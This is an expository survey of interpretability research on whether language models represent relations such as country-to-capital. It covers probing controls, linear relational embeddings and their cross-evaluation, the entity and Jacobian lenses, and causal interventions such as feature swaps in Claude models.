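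*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested which information used by a probe also affects the model's output. It split activations into SAE features and ranked them separately by how much the probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Turning off features that ranked highly on both measures changed the model's output much more often than turning off the same number of random features. Turning off features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore rely on some information that the model uses and some that it doesn't, and the probe's weights don't distinguish between them.

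### An audit of geometric relations

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, applied most of these controls to one set of relations. They used engineering sketches of points, lines, circles and arcs, written as text with their coordinates and sizes. In the original files, designers had recorded constraints between shapes, such as a requirement that two lines stay parallel. The researchers deleted these records, gave the text to eight language models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on pairs of shapes to recover the missing constraint. The possible labels were seven relations (coincident, parallel, perpendicular, tangent, equal, midpoint and concentric) and "no constraint".

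A second set of probes predicted whether the sketch as a whole had too few constraints to fix its shape, just enough, or too many. The scores are macro-F1, which combines the share of each label's cases that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, then averages over the labels.

| What produced the answer | Relation between two shapes | State of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
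| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Tree model on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Probe on random networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Probe on trained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Training raises scores by 0.17 to 0.22 on relations between shapes but by only 0.04 to 0.05 on whole sketches, where random networks already score almost as well as trained models. The slightly higher scores for whole sketches in the bottom row therefore don't show that the models represent sketches better than relations. Part of the gain on relations depends on the order in which the text lists the shapes, since shuffling the order lowered the trained models' scores by 0.11 to 0.13. Even then, they scored 0.06 to 0.10 higher than random networks that read the shapes in the original order.

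The shuffled-label control ruled out much less. Selectivity was 0.558 to 0.597, so the probes scored about 0.12 on shuffled labels, which is chance. The test sketches were new, so memorising random labels in training would not have helped a probe classify them.

The tree model, a combination of many small decision trees, also scores about 0.70 on relations without using a language model. All the information is in the coordinates, so the probes can't show that the models have information that the text lacks. Training seems to put the relation into a form that a linear probe can read. The algebra for dogs and oaks applies here too. If each line is horizontal or vertical, a linear probe can't separate parallel from perpendicular pairs by adding a score for each line, so the network must have done some of the combining in such cases. How much it did is harder to tell, because the types of shape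 already rule out many answers, such as "concentric" for two straight lines.

Liang and colleagues then prompted the models to name the constraint between two shapes. Each prompt ended with the shapes' names and a space for the constraint, and the label whose first token had the highest score counted as the model's answer. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, while the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on the same pairs. Mistral-7B's answer was "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain labels raised the range to 0.142–0.380. Four worked examples raised one model's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

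This gap may partly reflect an uneven test. The probes had learned from thousands of labelled pairs how designers use these constraints, while the models had to guess. Two lines that happen to be parallel could still be labelled "no constraint" because no designer had linked them, and a model that answered "parallel" would be marked wrong despite describing the geometry correctly. But this can't account for answering "coincident" almost every time.

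The researchers also intervened on three of the models. They added noise to one shape at the input, kept the 127 to 147 cases per model in which this changed the probe's prediction, and then restored the shape's original activation at one layer. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases, and restoring it at the layer the probe reads did so in 44% to 58%. This shows that information about a shape travels through the layers to the place where the probe reads it. The experiment didn't measure the models' own answers, so it doesn't show whether anything else in the model depends on that information.

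They did measure the models' answers in their steering experiments, where they added the average difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" pairs to the activations. At the strongest setting, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", no more than random directions sometimes achieved. Steering the state of the whole sketch never produced the intended answer, even when it changed almost every answer. A single direction may be too crude to steer relations that the models represent differently from one sketch to another.

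Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on only 400 labelled pairs with LoRA, a method that adjusts a model through small added matrices, the three models scored 0.637 to 0.699. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.611 to 0.627, and the best tree model scored 0.484. What the models had already learned evidently made the relations easier to pick up. But LoRA can change a model's representations as well as its answers. As Liang and colleagues point out, its success therefore doesn't show that the models already had the relations and lacked only a way to report them.

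### Relations that a probe can read and a model doesn't report

Other researchers have found the same kind of gap between what probes can read and what models answer. When Yuchi and colleagues asked seven models which of two numbers was larger, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where 50% is chance, although probes could read the right answer with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read what a request would require of an AI system, such as looking something up or changing a record. The probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, but the same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words.

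The gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers varies with the kind of question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared models' answers with those of probes trained to pick the right option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 19.6 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 29.3 points more accurate on questions that test for age bias. On most tests of factual knowledge, the difference was less than one point. Facts like "Paris is the capital of France" resemble those in the factual tests, so if a probe can read such a fact, the model can probably report it too. The probe's training may also explain part of the largest gap. About half the bias questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, and the probe could learn this from its labels, but the model was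 not told.

Sometimes researchers look only at the questions a model gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the last layer in such cases, and it recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. It is tempting to conclude that the model had the answer and then lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample, which works as follows with two possible answers:

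| Correct answer | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | −2 | Paris |
| Rome | 0 | −1 | Paris |

This model always answers "Paris". When that is wrong, a probe on its last layer could give the right answer every time, but so could anyone who looked at the model's score for "Rome". The scores still contain the information that the probe reads from the activations, so the error is only in how the model ranks its answers.

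To test whether real models lose information when they turn their final activations into scores, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, and another on its scores. The model had to recall which of six tasks the prompt had assigned to a name. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, neither decoder was detectably more accurate than the other. But their accuracies, 14% and 18%, were both close to the 17% expected from random guessing, so the test was too weak to settle much.

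### When the model succeeds and the probe fails

The opposite gap also occurs. Nadaf studied function vectors, which researchers make by averaging a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Adding such a vector can make a model do the task without examples. Nadaf tested six models on twelve tasks, including naming a country's capital and naming the kind of thing a word stands for. To read answers from intermediate layers, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to those layers as if they were the last.

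In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens couldn't find the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. Both methods counted as successful at 10% accuracy, which is a low threshold. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, but no decoder that Nadaf tried could find it in the other five. One explanation is that the added vector carries an instruction, such as to give the capital, and the model computes the answer afterwards. When Nadaf read the vectors themselves with the same final step, the results were incoherent mixtures of words, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. If the model retrieves Peru's capital only in its later layers, a probe's failure to find "Lima" earlier on is no evidence that the model lacks this knowledge.

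A probe can also fail because it is a bad instrument. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B sets of rules describing two routes, each leading through a series of states to a reward, and asked for the better first move. The model chose correctly on all 60 two-step problems and on 48 of 60 four-step ones. Sion then trained a probe to identify the second state on the route the model had not chosen, and scored it on matched pairs of problems, counting a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs correct, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

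Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even the first state on the chosen route, which was written in the prompt. The probe had represented each state by the embedding of its name, outside any context. When Sion used activations from the prompt instead, a new probe got up to about 69% of pairs right. This didn't show that the model represented the other route, because only two states were possible at that step, and a control that found the state on the chosen route and picked the other one got 82%. The same shortcut can affect tests of capitals. If a prompt mentions France, Italy, Paris and Rome, a probe that has matched Italy with Rome can match France with Paris by elimination.

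Sion then designed problems in which elimination wouldn't work, and first tested the new probe on states it should be able to find. It correctly identified the first state on the chosen route 89% of the time, out of twelve possibilities. For the unchosen route it was right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. This is better evidence of absence than the original failure, because the probe worked on the chosen route. But it covers only one kind of probe at one place in the model, and the model may not need to represent the unchosen route to choose the right one.

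### Can a model know something it doesn't report?

A person who can't recall a colleague's name may still know it. If knowing is a standing disposition, as Chalmers describes stored beliefs, then someone can know an answer and still fail to produce it on one occasion. On this view, when a probe can read a relation that the model doesn't report, the model might know the relation but be unable to state it. Yuchi and colleagues describe their models this way in their paper's title.

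We credit the person with knowing the name because they can usually pick it from a list, reject wrong suggestions, or remember it an hour later, and the comparison leaves this out. Being able to find the information somewhere isn't enough. A tree model can recover the relations in a sketch from the bare coordinates, but no one would say that the coordinates know which lines are parallel. A probe also reads relations from a random network at about four times the chance score, and few people would say that the network knows them. Anyone who claims that a model has knowledge it doesn't express therefore needs signs that the information is available to the model.

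One such sign would be success in another form of the same task. The models that failed to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580 compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, and more worked examples improved their answers to the mixed questions. So they have some grasp of "larger than" but can't reliably apply it across notations.

Another sign would be if a model's own activations could be used to repair its errors, as long as the repair didn't supply the answer. When Pythia-1.4B gave a wrong answer, Ravulapalli and Chadha tried steering it towards the correct answer and, separately, towards whatever answer a probe read from its activations. The table compares the number of errors each method repaired with the number repaired by steering in a random direction.

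| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's reading | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

Steering towards the correct answer repaired most errors at both stages, but this is weak evidence that the model already had the answer, because the researchers provided it. The 174 repairs late in training are better evidence, because the probe read the target from the model's own activations. However, the model might not use that direction when nobody intervenes.

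Fine-tuning could give clearer evidence of what a model already knew when testing facts than when testing geometry. A model can learn from examples how to work out whether two lines are parallel, so new correct answers after training may reflect a new skill. But it can't work out the capital of Peru from the capitals of European countries. Suppose a probe can read "Lima" from a model that doesn't name it when asked, and researchers fine-tune the model to name capitals using only European examples. If the model then answers "Lima" for Peru, the fact must have been in the model before the fine-tuning.

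## Does a linear map from subjects to objects capture the relation itself?

A probe learns from a researcher's labels, so it can pick up a relation that the model doesn't use. Researchers can reduce this risk by deriving a map from the model's own computation. When a model reads a question about the capital of France, its activation at "France" leads to a later activation that produces "Paris". If one simple map described that step for every country, it might be how the model represents the relation between a country and its capital.

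The best-studied formula of this kind is the linear relational embedding (LRE), a matrix and an offset that turn a model's representation of a subject into its prediction of the related object. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed it around 2000 as a way to represent relations in neural networks. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for LREs in models trained only to predict text.

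### Deriving the map

Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer activation that produces the object's first token. F is the computation that takes the model from s to o when the prompt expresses the relation. F is complicated, but it is approximately linear near any one subject.

Single numbers are enough to show how. Suppose that F(2) = 5, and that a tiny increase in s raises o by three times as much. The slope is 3, so the line is o = 3s − 1, and for s = 2.5 it predicts 6.5. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so there is a slope for every pairing of an input number with an output number. The table of all these slopes is called the Jacobian, W, and the line becomes:

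o ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

A good approximation for one subject shows very little. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a Jacobian can reproduce a model's prediction for a given input almost exactly, but each input needs its own Jacobian. An LRE has to work for subjects it wasn't derived from. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation, and used:

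o ≈ βWs + b

The averaged slopes underestimate how much o changes from one subject to another, so the number β scales them up to compensate. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, β is set to 2.25.

The map was tested by putting its estimate of o through the model's final step and checking whether the top token matched the model's own answer. The map's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the two match. If a model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful map would have to give "Sydney" too.

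### Relations with and without a map

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, they found a linear map that matched the model for most subjects. Faithfulness averaged 0.59 over all the relations. It fell to 0.17 with β set to 0, which leaves only the offset and so gives every subject the same answer. The map for capitals had a faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87 across four wordings of the prompt, so it didn't depend on one phrase.

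Adding a fixed vector to s, without a matrix, matched the model less often than the LRE did. An LRE that started from the subject's initial embedding instead of s also did worse, which suggests that the early layers add information about France that the word's embedding doesn't contain in this form.

For some relations, no linear map worked well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations with the lowest scores mostly had people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. A researcher who treated an LRE as the test of knowledge would therefore miss many facts that GPT-J can recall.

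An LRE can also recover a fact that the model doesn't report. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model completed it correctly only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's LRE to the activation at "England", the correct object ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71%. This is better evidence of unreported knowledge than a probe usually gives, because the LRE is derived from how the model normally gets from subjects to objects.

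### One map for cities and foods

A map that takes cities to their countries might represent "is located in", or it might pick out whichever country the model associates with a thing. An example with four numbers per subject shows the difference. The first two numbers give the associated country, with (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan. The third marks a city and the fourth marks a food:

Lyon = (1, 0, 1, 0), Osaka = (0, 1, 1, 0)

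brie = (1, 0, 0, 1), sushi = (0, 1, 0, 1)

Let W keep the first two numbers and drop the others. Then W × Osaka = (0, 1), which is Japan, and W gives the right country for every city. But W × sushi is also (0, 1), so a map derived only from cities also gives the right country of origin for foods. W extracts the country associated with a subject, and nothing in it distinguishes being located in a country from originating there.

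In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation (cross-evaluation). They extended the original 47 relations to 79, deliberately including several with the same kind of object. Maps for relations whose objects are countries often worked on one another's subjects, and so did maps for opposites. They concluded that the maps mostly extract properties and don't capture individual relations.

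Some of the overlaps have nothing to do with meaning. A map that gives the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" begins with the same token as "tall". Another group of maps seemed to copy part of the subject, which is enough to find the mathematician a theorem is named after.

Other overlaps are less impressive. Three relations involving gender, whose subjects are occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics, scored about 0.65 whichever of their maps the team used, but guessing would score 0.5 if "man" and "woman" were the only possible answers and equally common. Not every shared property produced a shared map. The maps for gender split into one group for roles and another for names, and relations that the team had expected to share the property of age had nothing in common.

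In the original set of 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on the others. The evidence that maps extract a property of the subject, rather than the relation itself, therefore comes mainly from relations chosen because their objects overlap. In most of these, each subject has only one obvious country or gender, so a map for the relation would give the same answers as a map for the property.

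### Compressing the maps

Christ and colleagues first suspected that the maps shared structure because they could be compressed so much. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, so 47 of them have about 788 million. The team replaced them all with a tensor network, in which each relation has its own vector and a small shared set of weights turns that vector into a matrix. For example, if the network uses 50 numbers for each subject, 50 for each object and 30 for each relation, it needs 4,096 × 130 + 50 × 50 × 30 weights, or about 607,000. Networks with fewer than a million weights scored higher than the original 47 matrices.

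That comparison favours the networks because they were trained on the correct objects, whereas the original matrices were averages over eight examples. A network can also do well on its training pairs by memorising them. On new pairs from the larger set of relations, the average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common object.

Christ and colleagues also define "faithfulness" differently. They count how often a map gives the correct object, while Hernandez and colleagues count how often it gives the model's answer. If GPT-J is wrong about who someone's father is, a map that reproduces its answer counts as an error under Christ and colleagues' definition. Their scores therefore depend on both how much the model knows and how well a linear map approximates the model.

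If the networks had learned how relations in general differ from one another, they should be able to produce a matrix for a relation they hadn't seen. For ordinary relations, they managed this only when the new relation was so close to an old one that the two maps were interchangeable. They did much better on arithmetic, where, after learning some relations of the form "plus 5" or "minus 8", they produced maps for others with an average accuracy of 0.96. Addition and subtraction vary along a single scale, so a network can interpolate "plus 6" from nearby relations, but no similar scale runs from "is the capital of" to "is the currency of".

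### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

If the maps mostly read out what the model associates with a subject, the subjects alone should be enough to predict which maps will be faithful. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its LRE for capitals matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time, while its LRE for people's fathers matched only 7.5%.

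They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026 to find what a model is ready to say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens finds to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately. The Jacobian lens resembles an LRE without an offset. It averages the slopes over many varied prompts and output positions, multiplies an activation by that average, and shows which tokens score highest. Because of the averaging, the lens isn't tied to any particular relation.

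Rohweder and colleagues narrowed this to an entity lens, which averages the slopes only over things of the same type as the subject, such as other countries. Every prompt has the same neutral form, "France is known for". In their main version, they also subtract the activations of the other countries:

lens(s) = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here each sᵢ is another country's activation and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at sᵢ. The subtraction removes what the countries have in common, so for Russia "vodka" should rank above "Europe". The researchers then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question about a particular relation. The lens used no question, objects or examples of the relation. The ranks below are approximate conversions from the reported scores.

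| Relation | Faithfulness of the LRE | Typical rank of the answer in the entity lens |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 89% | 3 |
| Country to capital | 87.5% | 7 |
| Landmark to continent | 92% | 270 |
| Country to currency | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to father | 7.5% | 5,100 |
| Company to chief executive | 5% | 32,000 |

Across 28 relations, the lens score and faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues take this to mean that a relation is linear largely because its objects are already prominent in the subjects' representations. For example, a country's activation strongly suggests its capital even before the prompt asks for it, but a person's activation rarely suggests their father.

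The number of possible answers helps explain the exceptions in the table. A map can choose the right continent even if the landmark is only weakly associated with it, because there are only a few continents, but it can easily choose the wrong father from hundreds of possibilities. Judging only the first token also affects some scores. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, and a map can match that without identifying any university.

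The correlation is weaker in other models. It was 0.43 in GPT-J, and in Qwen3 8B it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the prompt, a change they made after seeing the low result. Counting how many of OLMo's training documents mention a relation's objects gave a correlation of 0.57, so the lens may partly detect how common the answers are. The lens was much worse at predicting which facts within a relation the map would get right. Some of those failures came from mistaken identity, as with the actor Barry Sobel, for whom the top tokens fitted a rabbi named Henry Sobel.

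### The part of the map that carries the relation

An LRE adds a subject term, βWs, to an offset, b, that is the same for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues also tested combining these terms from different maps. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city, such as Australia, and derived one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. When they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities but kept its offset, it still gave the correct capital for 12.

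The difference between the capital and the largest city is therefore mostly in the offset. The offset alone produced none of the capitals, so the map needs both parts. Perhaps the subject term for Australia raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, and the offset then raises the scores of capitals. This would match the additive arrangement described earlier, in which "capital" and "France" each raise the score of "Paris". The matrix isn't completely general, though. With a subject term from a prompt about currencies, the map produced only six capitals.

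Two relations can't always share a subject term. Suppose that Ann was born in France and lives in Japan, while Bo was born in Japan and lives in France. Let A be how much Ann's subject term favours France over Japan, and B the same for Bo. Let p be how much the offset for "was born in" favours France over Japan, and q the same for "lives in". For all four answers to be right:

Ann: A + p > 0 and A + q < 0, so p > q

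Bo: B + p < 0 and B + q > 0, so p < q

These can't both be true. If a model's maps gave the right answers for people like Ann and Bo, the two relations would need different matrices, and a single country extractor would not be enough. Capitals and largest cities can't test this, because no other country has Sydney as its capital and Canberra as its largest city. Rohweder and colleagues expected fathers and mothers to be the hardest comparison in their data, since the answers are all people. But the maps for those relations almost never produced the right name, so they couldn't be usefully compared.

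### Maps that do distinguish relations

Small networks trained on artificial facts can pass the test that Ann and Bo set. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. For each relation, they paired the subjects at random with objects from the same pool of 4,096, so neither the other relations' answers nor the kind of object offered any clue to the right answer.

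They proved that such a network can store these facts geometrically. Each subject's embedding contains a code for its object under every relation, and a small feed-forward block selects the code for the relation in the question. For example, Ann's embedding might be (France, Japan). "Where was she born?" selects the first part, and "Where does she live?" selects the second. The embedding's size needs to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In an alternative design, the embeddings are random and the later layers store the facts like a lookup table, so those layers need far more space.

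The networks learned something close to this design. For each relation, a separate linear map fitted on some subjects could recover the right objects for others. Because the facts were random, the objects couldn't be predicted from other facts, so the network must have stored them in the same format for every subject. Changing a subject's code for one relation usually changed the answer for that relation but not the answers for other relations.

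The researchers then froze the trained network, invented new random facts, and wrote them into the subjects' embeddings in the format they had found using the maps. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly. Its feed-forward block had learned to select an object by relation, whatever the facts were. Because one component handles every instance, this is very close to the mechanism that tacit knowledge of a relation seems to require.

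The theory also predicts that when such a network's embeddings are too small, the codes for different relations start to overlap. The network should then give an object that fits the subject but not the relation, such as "euro" when asked for the capital of France. In the smaller networks, 78% to 84% of the errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

It is less clear whether large language models work the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them to predict the output vector for the object's first token from the subject's activation. They tested three of the models on real facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database, and the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time. Always choosing the most common object would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. The information is often there in linear form,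 but the team notes that their evidence from these models is only correlational. They didn't show that a selector in a large model uses this information.

### When the method misses a linear map

A low LRE score can also result from a fault in the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's own probabilities. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the tense of a sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to "past", "present" and "future". The probe then predicted those probabilities from the model's activation on the sentence without the question. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

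The probe's top answer closely matched the model's for tense and for whether a statement is true, with F1 scores above 0.9 (1 is perfect) in both Llama and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. An LRE came close to the probe's scores only for truth. The comparison is imperfect because the probe learned from thousands of sentences and the two methods used different prompts. But it shows that the lack of a good LRE doesn't rule out a linear map.

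The probe predicts the model's answer, so it can succeed even when that answer is wrong. Llama was slightly worse at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the most common label, yet the probe's F1 score for matching Llama's answers was 0.88. Gemma gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence in this task, so a probe can score high on it without using any information about the sentence. Rewording the question changed the results for truth only a little in Llama but substantially in Gemma.

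A sentence's tense is a property of the sentence, although Valer and colleagues call such properties relational. Their results show that linear maps can read more from a model than LREs had suggested, but a probe that sorts sentences into past, present and future is extracting a property. It doesn't have to distinguish two relations between the same things, as a map would have to for Ann and Bo.

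### From a faithful map to knowledge of the relation

If a map derived from eight countries predicts the model's answers for other countries, the model must represent their capitals fairly uniformly, which correct answers alone don't show. The early layers might still add "Paris" to the activation at "France" and "Lima" to the activation at "Peru" through unrelated mechanisms. The uniform part would be how the model later reads out the capital, and Davies's condition for tacit knowledge requires a common cause at that step.

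But the map may not be specific to capitals. OLMo-3-7B correctly named both the capital and the largest city of all 22 countries in the swapping experiment, yet its map for capitals produced the right city for only 12. Its mistakes included Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. Texts often mention these cities alongside those countries, so in such cases the map captures an association between a country and a city, even though the model can identify the capital.

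## Do interventions show that a model uses a relation?

A linear map from countries to their capitals doesn't always match the model's own answers. To find out what those answers depend on, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how the answers change. If they remove whatever represents France and the model no longer answers "Paris", then the answer depends on France. This doesn't show that the model uses the relation between a country and its capital, because almost any damage to the subject of a question would spoil the answer.

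Beckmann and Queloz discuss a stricter criterion from recent philosophical work. By this criterion, a feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing, in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its task. They think steering showed this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but making Claude claim to be a bridge doesn't show it succeeding at a task. For a relation, success means giving the right object for each subject, so an intervention has to produce that result.

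### A test for "capital of"

Suppose that a prompt says "A nurse moved to France", and that a researcher has found the part of the activations that represents France. The researcher replaces it with the corresponding part for Japan or Peru, then asks for the capital of the country the nurse moved to. As a control, the researcher makes the same replacement and asks for her job. With three countries there are six possible swaps, and if the model uses the relation, its answers should be:

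| Country in the prompt | Country swapped in | Capital | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Japan | Tokyo | nurse |
| France | Peru | Lima | nurse |
| Japan | France | Paris | nurse |
| Japan | Peru | Lima | nurse |
| Peru | France | Paris | nurse |
| Peru | Japan | Tokyo | nurse |

If the swap only made the model drop its original answer and pick one of the other two capitals at random, each row would be correct half the time, but all six would be correct only once in 64 attempts. The control question tests for a different failure, in which the intervention makes a word like "Tokyo" appear in every answer. Adding the direction for "above" to a sentence about a cup may have had a similar effect.

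A model could pass this test without fully using the relation. The part that represents Japan might already contain "Tokyo", so the swap would supply the answer directly. The entity lens results make this plausible. It is less likely if, after the same swap, the model also answers "yen" when asked for the currency and "Asia" when asked for the continent.

A model with three separate routes, one for each country, would also pass a test that changes only the country, because each route would lead to the right capital. To find out whether the countries share a mechanism, the researcher has to keep the country fixed and change whatever represents "capital". If they do share one, replacing that part with the one for "currency" should change Paris to the euro, Tokyo to the yen and Lima to the sol. Damaging it should make the model get all three capitals wrong without affecting the currencies.

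### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed both the subject and the relation in one question. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so we can't tell from the text alone which it did.

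The researchers first built a replacement model, which replaces the neurons in Claude's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features. It keeps Claude's attention patterns for the prompt and adds error terms to correct for what the features miss. They used this model to compute an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

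In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, this group and the Texas features make the model more likely to answer "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model takes both steps in this case, although a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

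Since the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its values to a negative multiple of what they had been:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.
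- Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

To swap the state, they ran a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

A change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than a change to some other word, because Sacramento is the city the relation requires. Neither Austin nor Sacramento is the largest city in its state, so an association between states and their biggest cities can't explain the answers. The suppression experiments also suggest that the model represents the state and the request for a capital separately, since each could change without much effect on the other. The graphs for Oakland and Dallas had the same form, which is consistent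 with both questions using the same mechanism for capitals. If suppressing one set of "say a capital" features spoiled the answers for many states, that would be more direct evidence of a shared mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features that didn't represent US states, and some of these swaps changed the answer only when the intervention was stronger. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. If so, the mechanism may be more specialised than "is the capital of", which applies to countries as well as states.

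Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. But some agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic, because their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

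*ADAG* (2026) reports steering results for nearly the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a cluster of features labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%, as one would expect if the model had found the state but no longer gave its capital. Steering a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" on top at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, and "Oklahoma" could be the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model still seems to have been answering with a capital. Steering a cluster labelled "western state capitals" made almost no difference, and "Austin" stayed at 96.5%, although the label sounds just as relevant.

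### One swap, several questions

One swap from Texas to California tests very few instances of a relation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to make similar swaps on many more questions. The lens has a direction for each token that the model might be ready to output.

To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the amounts of the two concepts' directions in an activation and leave the rest of it unchanged. For example, if the spider direction is (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7), the swap changes the activation to (1, 5, 7). Real directions overlap, so the researchers must first calculate how much of each one the activation contains.

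For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. The team repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

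To test whether the ant direction simply contains some "6", the team also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. Swapping animals took effect earlier than swapping answers, by a median of about 17 percent. If the animal's direction had worked by supplying the number, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Their next experiment comes closest to the test with the nurse. They took several questions about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. They then extended this to four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve ordered pairs per question. Of the 192 trials, 76 gave exactly the answer the swap required, and doubling the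 strength of the swap raised this to 101.

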